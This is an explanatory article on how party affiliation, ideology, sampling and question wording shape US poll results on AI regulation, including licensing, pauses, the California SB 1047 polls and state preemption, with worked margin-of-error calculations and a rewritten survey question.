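# How Party and Ideology Relate to Support for AI Governance Measures: The Survey Evidence

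## How to read a party breakdown in an AI poll

US opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) usually include a party breakdown, a table that shows the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents in separate columns. Advocates, journalists and legislators cite these tables to argue that a proposed AI law has or lacks support across parties.

Democrats and Republicans can share a concern about AI in a poll while Washington is deadlocked over regulating it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold the view in its title. The figures come from AP-NORC, the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a news story on the same poll, describes "bipartisan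 concern". A few weeks earlier, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) had called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) tied the stalemate to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

Leaders also disagree within their own parties. In June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft plan, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that by September some House Democrats wanted Congress to delay its recess until it passed AI safeguards. States kept regulating AI after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

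Voters may agree while their leaders ignore them, or they may agree less than they appear to in the tables. Telling which is true takes a little arithmetic and some knowledge of how pollsters build a party column.

### The measures people are asked about

Four kinds of measure come up repeatedly. The strictest rule on release is licensing, which requires a developer to get a government body's permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Pre-release review is less strict and involves someone testing or examining a model before release. It may be voluntary or required, and may or may not include the power to block a release. Licensing and required testing count as one kind here because both impose a check before a model reaches the public.

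A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI beyond a stated level, until a set date or until developers meet a safety condition. Limits on open models apply to models that anyone can download and run because their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are publicly available. International bodies are the agencies, treaties and shared standards that governments would use to make or enforce rules together.

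Someone who tells AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast has not endorsed any of these. That person may want a pause, may only want companies to test more carefully, or may have no policy in mind.

### Party, leaners and ideology

Party in a poll is whatever respondents call themselves. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and published the results in *AI Toplines* (2026). In that survey, 35% called themselves Democrats, 34% Republicans, 28% independents and 3% something else. The institute then asked the 305 people who had named neither party which one they leaned towards, and 29% said the Democrats, 33% the Republicans and 38% neither. So about three in five of those who named neither party at first did lean towards one.

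Pollsters disagree about where to count leaners, the people who name a party only when asked which one they lean toward. The AI Policy Institute counts them as independents, while AP-NORC and the Pew Research Center count them with the parties. Under Pew's rule, each party group in the institute's poll would gain roughly 90 to 100 people, and the number of independents would fall from 305 to about 115. Whether that widens or narrows the gap between the parties on a given question depends on how leaners' answers differ from those of people who name a party straight away.

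These choices affect the independent column most. In spring 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 115 of them as independents, 72% of whom answered "too little". The August edition tabulated the same interviews but also counted people who had given no party as independents, which raised the group to 162 people and lowered the figure to 61%. The figures for Democrats and Republicans stayed at 77% and 53%.

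Polls ask about ideology separately from party, usually by having respondents place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The two overlap but do not match, since some Republicans are moderate and some Democrats are conservative. Some pollsters report both. HarrisX's *Forbes Tracking 5.6.2026* (2026) has one set of columns for party, another for ideology and a third for the respondent's 2024 presidential vote. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* singles out "very conservatives", supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and Republican men, three groups that overlap heavily but are not interchangeable. A claim about conservatives therefore needs figures from the ideology columns rather than the Republican column.

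### Who is in the sample

Pollsters recruit a probability panel at random. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* describes a panel recruited by random sampling of residential addresses, which gives nearly all adults some chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people for more than one and others for less, until the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, education and past vote.

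Weighting corrects only for differences that the pollster knows about and can measure. PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* cites Pew's warning that opt-in samples may not resemble the larger population. Random recruitment also has a problem, because most people decline. In AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), the weighted recruitment rate is 24.9% and the completion rate among panel members is 29.7%, which multiply to a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. AP-NORC therefore also relies on weighting to make up for the missing 92.6%, but it knows how it drew its sample, which is an advantage over a panel of volunteers.

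To check its opt-in method, the AI Policy Institute paid the polling firm YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions, and the answers were close. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the match suggests that such panels are consistent with each other and is weaker evidence of how either compares with a random sample.

Polls also differ in the population they aim to describe. AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg survey adults, Fox News polls registered voters, and the AI Policy Institute polls likely voters. Each narrower group leaves out people who differ from those who remain. Voters are on average older than non-voters, and in Fox's polling people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI is moving too fast. A voter sample can therefore show more worry than an adult sample even when the questions are worded identically.

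Each pollster also decides who counts as a "likely voter." In Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 74% of respondents called themselves extremely likely to vote in the midterms and another 13% very likely. One pollster might keep only the 74%, another might keep the full 87%, and a third might also use voting records. Each definition may exclude different kinds of people from the two parties.

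### Three claims inside the word "bipartisan"

Writers use "bipartisan" for three different results, any of which can occur without the others. A *majority in both parties* means more than half of Democrats and more than half of Republicans support an item. A *small party gap* means the two percentages are close together, whether high or low. *Equal intensity* means similar shares of each party feel strongly about the item. The figures below are invented.

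| Invented item | Democrats in support (strongly) | Republicans in support (strongly) | Majority in both | Small gap | Equal intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% (50%) | 55% (20%) | Yes | No | No |
| B | 42% (25%) | 40% (8%) | No | Yes | No |
| C | 70% (30%) | 45% (30%) | No | No | Yes |
| D | 70% (50%) | 68% (18%) | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities of both parties support item A, but the level of support differs by 23 points. Support for item B is similar in the two parties, and most members of each do not support it. Supporters of item C are equally committed in both parties, but they are a minority among Republicans. Item D is the most likely to mislead, because its headline figures are nearly identical for the two parties, but half of Democrats and fewer than a fifth of Republicans care much about it.

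Real results show the same patterns. AP-NORC's 76% and 54% resemble item A, with a majority in each party and a 22-point gap. In 2025, Pew found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The gap is only one point, and the Republican share is just short of a majority.

Intensity of support is harder to find, since many pollsters publish only total support. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned, reports both. Of 750 Republican voters, 77% backed a plan for government testing of advanced AI, 47% strongly and 30% somewhat. The sample included no Democrats, so these figures cannot show whether intensity was equal across the parties.

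### The margin on a party gap

A party gap is the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' support for the same item. Its margin of error is much larger than the one reported for the poll as a whole.

That margin measures the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a margin of 3 points at the 95% level means that if the same survey were run 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the truth. For a simple random sample and a percentage near 50, the margin in points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people surveyed. Weighting makes the margin larger. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance (the square of the uncertainty).

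The AI Policy Institute, for example, states a margin of error of 4.2 points for its June survey of 1,007 likely voters. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.85, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed about 339 Republicans. Dividing by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 183, so any Republican percentage has a margin of error of 7.2 points. The toplines imply roughly 350 Democrats, which gives an effective sample of about 189 and a margin of 7.1 points.

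The gap inherits the uncertainty of both. The two groups are separate people, so their errors are independent, and the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(7.2² + 7.1²) ≈ 10 points.

(Pew's well-known advice to double the margin is for something else, one candidate's lead over another in the same sample, where one share tends to rise as the other falls.)

A 6-point gap in this survey is therefore consistent with a true gap anywhere from 16 points in the same direction to 4 points in the opposite direction, so the parties may not differ at all. An 11-point gap, the largest the institute reports between the parties, is barely outside the margin of error. The margin shrinks when support is lopsided, to about 7 points when both parties are near 85%, but a 5-point gap would still fall within it.

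The institute heads its comparison of the parties "Partisan differences are negligible". That is too strong for any single item near 50%, because a poll this imprecise can fail to detect a gap that isn't small. To reduce the margin of error on a gap to 5 points, at the same design effect, the institute would need about 1,400 people from each party and a total sample of about 4,000.

Using one design effect for every group is an approximation, so margins by party are better when the pollster publishes them. For a May 2026 poll of 1,117 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of 5.9 points for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats. For a June poll of 3,040 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported 4.6 for Republicans and 4.1 for Democrats. The June poll included 1,706 Democrats, and a margin of 4.1 points for a group that size implies a design effect near 3, well above the design effect for Republicans in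 the same poll.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Leaners counted with parties | Democrats / Republicans | Approximate margin on the party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | No | 350 / 339 | 10 points |
| AP-NORC, May | 1,117 adults, probability | Yes | 486 / 412 | 8 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adults, probability | Yes | 643 / 515 | 7.5 points |
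| AP-NORC, June | 3,040 adults, probability | Yes | 1,706 / 878 | 6 points |

The same caution applies to a claimed majority. AP-NORC's autumn poll had 2,140 respondents, more than one of its May and June polls and fewer than the other, so the margin of error on its Republican figure is probably around 5 points. The 22-point gap is far larger than that. The Republican majority, at 54%, is likely but not certain, because a 5-point margin would extend down to 49%.

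### Fifteen comparisons at once

The AI Policy Institute compares the parties on fifteen items. By convention, a gap "clears the margin" if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If the parties did not differ on any item and the items were independent, the chance that at least one gap would still clear the margin is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A reader who reports only the widest gap may therefore be reporting noise, even if that gap clears the margin.

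The usual remedy is to set a stricter significance threshold for each item. Dividing the 5% threshold by fifteen widens the 10-point margin to about 15 points, so the institute's 11-point gap is no longer significant. This correction errs toward missing real differences, and a gap expected from an earlier poll is less suspect than one found by scanning the items.

Fifteen small gaps are not fifteen separate confirmations that the parties agree, because the same 339 Republicans answered every item. If the panel happened to recruit Republicans who are unusually wary of AI, most of the gaps would shift together. A second survey with new respondents would be better evidence than ten more items in the first.

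### Errors that the margin leaves out

These calculations cover only sampling error. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) because it is the only measure of uncertainty that pollsters give the public. For opt-in panels, even the estimate of sampling error rests on an assumption. Narrative Strategies, a communications firm that polls on AI, notes that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to its sample and reports a comparable estimate instead.

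The margin of error that pollsters state leaves out much of a poll's actual error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the historical error was 6 to 7 points either way, about twice the margin that pollsters usually state. Election polls can be checked against the vote count, but a poll question on AI licensing has no such count to check against, so its full error is unknown.

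Party gaps on similar questions can differ widely between polls. In late September 2026, AP-NORC found a 22-point party gap on whether AI is developing too fast. About four months earlier, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 5 points. If each gap has a margin of error of 8 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 11. The observed difference is 17 points, so sampling error does not easily explain it. The polls also used different wording and panels, and much happened in the four months between them. The two results alone cannot show which of these factors mattered.

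### What to look up before trusting a breakdown

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Six things are worth finding, along with the dates of the interviews:

- The sponsor, who usually chooses what to ask and which result to put in the headline. An advocacy group's poll can be sound, but it needs the other five checks more.
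- The sample: adults, registered voters or likely voters, from a random or an opt-in panel, with leaners counted in or out of the parties.
- The full wording of the item. ARI told its Republican respondents that President Trump was considering the testing plan before it asked whether they supported it.
- The order of the questions. Just before that item, ARI had asked how worried people were about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI.
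- The share unsure, by party. In the Annenberg researchers' spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to lead on regulating AI. But 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were not sure. Among those who chose a side the figures are 79% and 76%, and a 10-point gap has become one of 3.
- The number of people in each party column. If the pollster gives no margin by party, these numbers and the overall margin are enough to work one out.

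## How question wording changes support and the party gap

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans on two of the questions, and Republicans were 9 points more supportive on another. Someone could therefore support very different claims by quoting only one question. The institute published the full text of every question, so readers can work out how the wording affected the answers.

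### Eight questions about oversight

Five of the eight questions are forced choices, in which respondents pick between two stated positions. The other three each describe a single proposal, summarise the case for and against it, and ask whether respondents support or oppose it. Every question has a "not sure" option.

| What respondents judged | Format | All | Democrats | Republicans | Higher party |
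|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety standards, against no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 82% | 77% | Democrats by 5 |
| Focus on safety review, against focus on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 74% | 62% | Democrats by 12 |
| Formal review before release, against light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68% | 76% | 64% | Democrats by 12 |
| Required review, against voluntary review | Forced choice | 65% | 70% | 62% | Democrats by 8 |
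| Government-led standards, against company-led | Forced choice | 62% | 67% | 61% | Democrats by 6 |
| A bill in Congress to require safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 72% | 72% | Level |
| A formal review process that White House officials are considering | Support or oppose | 65% | 64% | 66% | Republicans by 2 |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 56% | 65% | Republicans by 9 |

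Support is an average of about 9 points higher among Democrats on the forced-choice questions, but about 4 points higher among Republicans on the support-or-oppose questions. The party gap on international cooperation also varies with question format. The institute's support-or-oppose question on shared safety standards has a 6-point gap, but when a Fox News poll asked voters to choose, 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently.

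Two rows of the table have caused confusion because both describe a formal review before release. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprinted USA Today story, reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support such a review, while the institute's own report gives 64% and 66%. Both pairs of figures are correct because they come from separate questionnaire items, 12 and 15.

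Item 12 told respondents that some White House officials were considering an executive order to set up a more formal review, and that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much government control over which products reach the public. Item 15 told them that some officials wanted a process like the one for new drugs. It asked them to choose between that and "light-touch oversight", in which the government relies mostly on companies' own tests and steps in mainly after problems occur. The newspaper's 76% is therefore the share of Democrats who preferred review to light-touch oversight as described in the question.

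Nearly all the movement between the two items comes from Democrats, whose support rose from 64% to 76%, while Republican support slipped from 66% to 64%. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes. The same people answered both items, and even if their two answers were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 9 points on the Democrats' 12-point rise and about 13 points on the 14-point swing in the party gap. Answers to two such similar questions are surely correlated, so the true margins are smaller.

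It is harder to establish why Democrats moved, because several things changed at once. The mention of the White House may be one reason. In this sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of President Trump's performance, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, found that 55% of registered voters had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Republicans lead by 9 points on the item on national security testing, which also describes something the present government is already doing, while the parties are level on the item about a bill in Congress, which doesn't mention the administration. But the alternative offered in the question also changed. Light-touch oversight appealed to 24% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats, so a question that offers it by name will tend to widen the party gap.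 To separate the two explanations, the institute would have had to mention the White House to a random half of its sample.

### The widest gap is 17 points

The widest party gap in the full tables of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) is 17 points. Given a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. Two questions about banning local data centers have gaps of 14 and 15 points, and two of the forced choices in the table above have gaps of 12. All five gaps are wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the Institute described in its report as the widest in the study.

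None of the five appears in the report's chart of fifteen items, and Democrats are the more restrictive party in all five. After correcting for multiple comparisons across the survey's roughly 23 policy items, a gap must be about 16 points to be significant, and the 17-point gap still is. The institute's own data therefore contradict the claim that partisan differences are negligible, at least for the choice between a ban and no regulation.

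Republican support is between 61% and 64% on four of the forced choices. These are solid majorities, but a chart heading in the same report puts Republican support above 65% on "every oversight measure tested".

### What the alternative does

The institute asked people to choose between policies in three pairings. Required standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and beat a ban by 66% to 21%. A ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but people who chose the ban in that pairing may still prefer standards to a ban.

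The ban was essentially the same each time. It would have made it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown that they would be safe. Support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. At least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

These answers are consistent, because anyone who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would give them. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for a ban, which seems right. The alternative also changed the party gap on the ban, which was 17 points when the alternative was no regulation and 8 points when it was standards.

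Support for banning new data centers also depended on the alternative. Two questions used identical wording for the ban, which would allow no new data centers in the respondent's community. In all, 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. This time support fell by about the same amount in both parties, from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans, so the party gap barely changed.

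The guardrails in that question cover safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, and a respondent may have wanted only one of these. They don't address the usual complaints about data centers, which according to the Miami Herald include energy and water use, noise and electronic waste. The same article reports a Gallup survey in which 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. The three figures for a local ban or something close to it are therefore 70%, 57% and 38%, and campaigners on either side could cite whichever suits them.

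The institute's report also states that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. Those respondents were choosing between a data center with guardrails and one with no rules. When respondents could refuse the data center, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the version with guardrails.

The report's methodology describes "split-sample experiments", in which random groups of respondents would see different versions of a question. The crosstabs, however, show between 1,005 and 1,007 people answering every policy item, so apparently everyone saw every version. That gives a precise measure of how many people changed their answer, but the first answer may have influenced the second. A person who has just rejected unregulated data centers may notice the guardrails in the next question more than they otherwise would.

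### Agreement and missing costs

The highest figures in the survey come from three agree-or-disagree statements. In total, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

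This format encourages acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Agreeing is easy and polite, and people tend to think of reasons a statement might be true before reasons it might be false. Survey researchers detect the effect by giving a statement to half of a sample and its opposite to the other half. On many subjects, the percentages agreeing in the two halves add up to more than 100%, which could not happen if everyone were responding only to what the statements said. People with weak opinions are the most likely to acquiesce.

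Opt-in panels add to this problem because some members rush through surveys for the reward without reading the questions. The Pew Research Center warns that these respondents tend to give positive answers like "yes" or "approve", and that their answers have led news organisations to retract stories. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. That should help with respondents who aren't reading, but it doesn't correct for attentive people who are inclined to agree.

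None of the three statements mentions a drawback, either. Support for a policy generally falls when a question includes one, since respondents otherwise often assume there is none. The institute's support-or-oppose items do give opponents' reasons, such as red tape and slower innovation. Between 13% and 23% of respondents opposed the three oversight items, while between 6% and 8% disagreed with the three statements. The policies also differ, so the difference can't all be attributed to wording, but it is in the expected direction. Even the support-or-oppose items don't quantify the drawbacks, so "slow innovation" could mean a two-week delay or the loss of an industry.

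Opponents of regulation write agree-disagree items too. TechNet, an association of technology executives, commissioned a poll of 2,065 registered voters in June 2025, in which 69% agreed that a "patchwork" of state AI laws would entrench big developers and make it harder for small companies to compete (TechNet, 2025). Few voters are likely to have considered this prediction about market structure, and the statement gives them a causal explanation and someone to blame, with no counterargument.

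### Premises that do the persuading

A survey question can also contain a claim about the issue. Respondents who agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI had first read, in the same item, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems". Anyone who accepts that claim would find it hard to oppose congressional action. The item also leaves no accurate answer for people who think the risk is small but would be happy for Congress to look into it.

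Mentioning a danger tends to raise support for rules against it, but not reliably. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds in its review of earlier work that support for regulation tends to increase when people become aware of specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions. However, the institute's item on national security testing, which lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, had the lowest support of the eight items.

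The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, mainly objects to loaded premises in a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm whose report tests messages for Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a question that asked respondents to choose between help for workers "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits and incentives for companies even if they profit while eliminating jobs. The objection is sound because neither option fits the view of a voter who thinks that AI will raise both profits and wages.

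ITIF's second charge is weaker. It accuses Blue Rose of treating an economy "rigged for the elite" as an established fact and then presenting 64% agreement as confirmation. The slides of Blue Rose Research (2026) show that respondents had to choose between that phrase and the statement that things in America are mostly fair for everyone, which 26% chose. The options were blunt, but respondents could reject the premise. ITIF also objects that the firm led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and gave less prominence to the nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, and it would apply to most sponsors of polls, including those on ITIF's side of the argument.

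### Words that respondents have to fill in

The institute's items use "safety testing" and similar phrases for at least three arrangements. In one item, government experts test models under existing arrangements with companies. In another, a law requires the companies to conduct the tests themselves. A third refers to a "formal safety review process" without specifying who conducts the review or what happens to a model that fails. Respondents have to fill in these details themselves, and two people who both answer "support" may have made opposite assumptions.

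Item 12 was also ambiguous in another way. On June 2, eight days before interviewing began, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models voluntarily. A voter who follows the news could have thought the order "under consideration" was that one, or a stricter one to follow.

The off switch question is even vaguer. The institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism and lists three possibilities: controlling the specialised chips, controlling access to the model once it is in use, and controlling power and network connections at the data center. These differ greatly in cost and intrusiveness. The 86% result is good evidence that voters like the idea of being able to turn AI off, but a legislator can't use it to decide which of the three mechanisms to write into a bill.

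Vague wording can hide a party gap as well as inflate support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" and found that political ideology did not shape their answers. Left and right may want the same thing, or they may have had different regulations in mind, and the question cannot distinguish the two. The study also includes a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals whose features vary at random, which is a better way to find out what they want regulation to contain.

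People may not all understand "AI" to mean the same thing. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a replication of an earlier poll with 500 US adults, followed by AI-assisted interviews about what they had been thinking of. It concludes that people were not evaluating the same AI. However, Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which using the term "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" made little difference to which applications respondents thought used the technology. That survey predates ChatGPT and the question was about facts, not policy, so it offers little evidence of how the choice of term would affect answers to a question on regulation.

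### "Not sure", the middle option and question order

In polling experiments going back decades, many more people choose "don't know" when the question offers it than volunteer it when it doesn't. The balance among those who still give an opinion usually changes much less. Omitting the option can therefore turn a plurality into a majority without changing anyone's mind. In the institute's item on national security testing, 59% were in favour, 23% against and 18% not sure. Support rises to 72% if the unsure are excluded.

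A middle option works in a similar way, and its label matters. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, or "equally concerned and excited", and 37% chose the middle option. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters "totally neutral" as the middle option, and 19% chose it. A person with strong mixed feelings fits Pew's middle option but not the institute's. Any comparison of Pew's 52% concerned with the institute's 56% should account for this difference, as well as differences in the samples and the rest of the wording.

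Question order matters because earlier questions put certain thoughts in respondents' minds, and because people try to be consistent with what they have just said. Researchers deal with this by randomising the order of questions and of the options within each question. Pew, for instance, rotates "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" when it asks about AI's effect on employment. The institute's published questionnaire has a single order. If respondents saw it that way, they read about losing control of AI, machines smarter than humans and the off switch before they chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. The no-regulation option was listed first, and the toplines don't show whether the order varied.

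### Six polls on one California bill

In 2024, California legislators considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and would have allowed the state to sue over serious harm. Between May and September, groups for and against the bill polled Californians about it.

| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose | Democrats / Republicans in support |
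|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, May | 77% | not given | not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% | 71% / 44% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% | 25% | 72% / 57% |
| Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% | 46% | not given |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | 70% | not given | not given |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 62% | 25% | 68% / 53% |

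The bill's sponsors, its opponents and the institute all got poll results they could use. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and the chamber opposed it. The institute says its mission is to advocate oversight of AI, to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and to pressure lawmakers to act.

The chamber's pollster printed the full question in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). Respondents read that the bill would create a new agency to determine how AI models can be developed. They also read that small startups could face fines in the tens of millions for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The question did not include a reason for the bill or any argument from its supporters. Just before asking it, the pollster told respondents that AI could bring the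 state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs.

The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported objections to the question's wording. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called it a push poll question about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The magazine pointed out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which excludes small startups. A spokeswoman for the chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the financial penalties. Her reply justifies, at most, mentioning the fines. It doesn't explain why the question left out the spending threshold or gave only one side's arguments.

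The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey*, from July 2024, included arguments from both sides, among them the worry that such laws would harm small and open-source developers most. The institute's next survey, *Poll*, found 65% support. Critics still distrusted the wording, so in September the institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

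This is the most useful poll of the six because an opponent of the sponsor helped word it. Its result fell within the range of the institute's own results, 59% to 70%, and was 34 points above the chamber's. The institute's earlier questions therefore do not seem to have inflated support by much, at least on this bill. The respondents still came from online panels, so the collaboration checked the wording but not the sample. Legislators also amended the bill during the summer, which may explain some of the variation in the table.

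The party gap fell even within the joint poll, from 15 points on the main question to 3 points after the institute named people on each side of the bill. The supporters it named included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the critics included former Democratic House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. On this second question, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans sided with the supporters. Most of the narrowing came from Democrats, who had just learned that Pelosi opposed the bill.

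### National standard or blocked states

Polls on preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules, also conflict. TechNet (2025) announced that 75% of Americans wanted a single national AI policy. Toscano and Bailey (2025), in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, asked 763 voters about legislation that would "block states from regulating AI for ten years", and most opposed it. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes preemption and found the same 3-to-1 margin in a later poll.

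The two results are compatible because a voter may want one national standard and still object to blocking state regulation before that standard exists. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which offered this position as an option, 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law, 20% would let states set their own rules and 16% would bar states from regulating. People in the first group can answer yes to TechNet's question and no to the Institute for Family Studies' question, so each sponsor's wording added them to the side it favored.

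The level of government people prefer also depends on whether the question mentions inaction by Congress. In Bold Decision's poll, Californians preferred federal to state policy on AI by 51% to 25%. A month later, in the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead "if Congress remains inactive" and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

Sponsors sometimes defend their neutrality with evidence. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 people on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies. They report that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of the AI industry, and they take this as proof that the survey was not biased against AI companies. The complaints are weak proof because, by their figures, 71% of Americans see AI as concerning or a big threat, and people with strong views often find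 a neutral question hostile.

Toscano and Stone's survey also included a randomised experiment. Each respondent considered a candidate of a randomly chosen party who took one of three positions on AI. Candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children gained support from both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation. Because the combinations were randomly assigned, differences between the groups come from the candidate's party and position. However, the experiment varied the policy, not the words describing it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to a wording test. Its respondents judged the same imagined AI project in three randomly assigned versions: one with safeguards, one without, and one as a control. The institute's data-center questions should have been randomised in this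 way. Such experiments are scarce for the main proposals in US AI policy, and most evidence about wording comes from comparing polls that differ in several ways at once.

### Rewriting a weak item

The institute's item on losing control of AI, which drew 84% agreement, has most of the faults described so far. Respondents agree or disagree with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed.

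The first fix is to remove the premise. A pollster who wants to know whether people think the risk is serious should ask that separately, after the policy question, to avoid priming people's answers to it. The remaining statement, "Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI", is fairer but still has almost no content.

The question next needs to replace "address" with a specific action. For example, it could say that a federal agency would test whether people can reliably shut down and correct a model, and that the developer could not release the model until it passed. The question also needs to define "powerful", which could mean costing more than $100 million to train, the threshold in the California bill. Respondents would then know who acts and what happens when a model fails.

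A drawback of testing is that it would delay releases, though nobody knows by how much. A pollster can therefore tell a random half of respondents that the delay would be about one month and the other half that it would be about six months. If support hardly differs between the two groups, people are not weighing the delay.

Finally, a real alternative should replace agree and disagree. "No regulation" would be too easy to beat, as the ban showed. The option that companies and their allies defend is closer to this: developers decide for themselves and answer for the damage afterwards. Each option should carry one drawback and run to about the same length. The result might read:

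> Some AI models cost more than $100 million to train. Which approach to these models would you prefer?
>
> Companies decide when a model is ready for release. People it harms can sue, but nobody outside the company has to test it first.
>
> A federal agency tests whether people can shut the model down and correct it. The company cannot release it until it passes, which would delay release by about [one month / six months].
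>
> Not sure

Pollsters should randomize the order of the first two options, then ask how strongly respondents hold their preference. They could first give respondents who know little about AI a short briefing with arguments from both sides, as the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland does.

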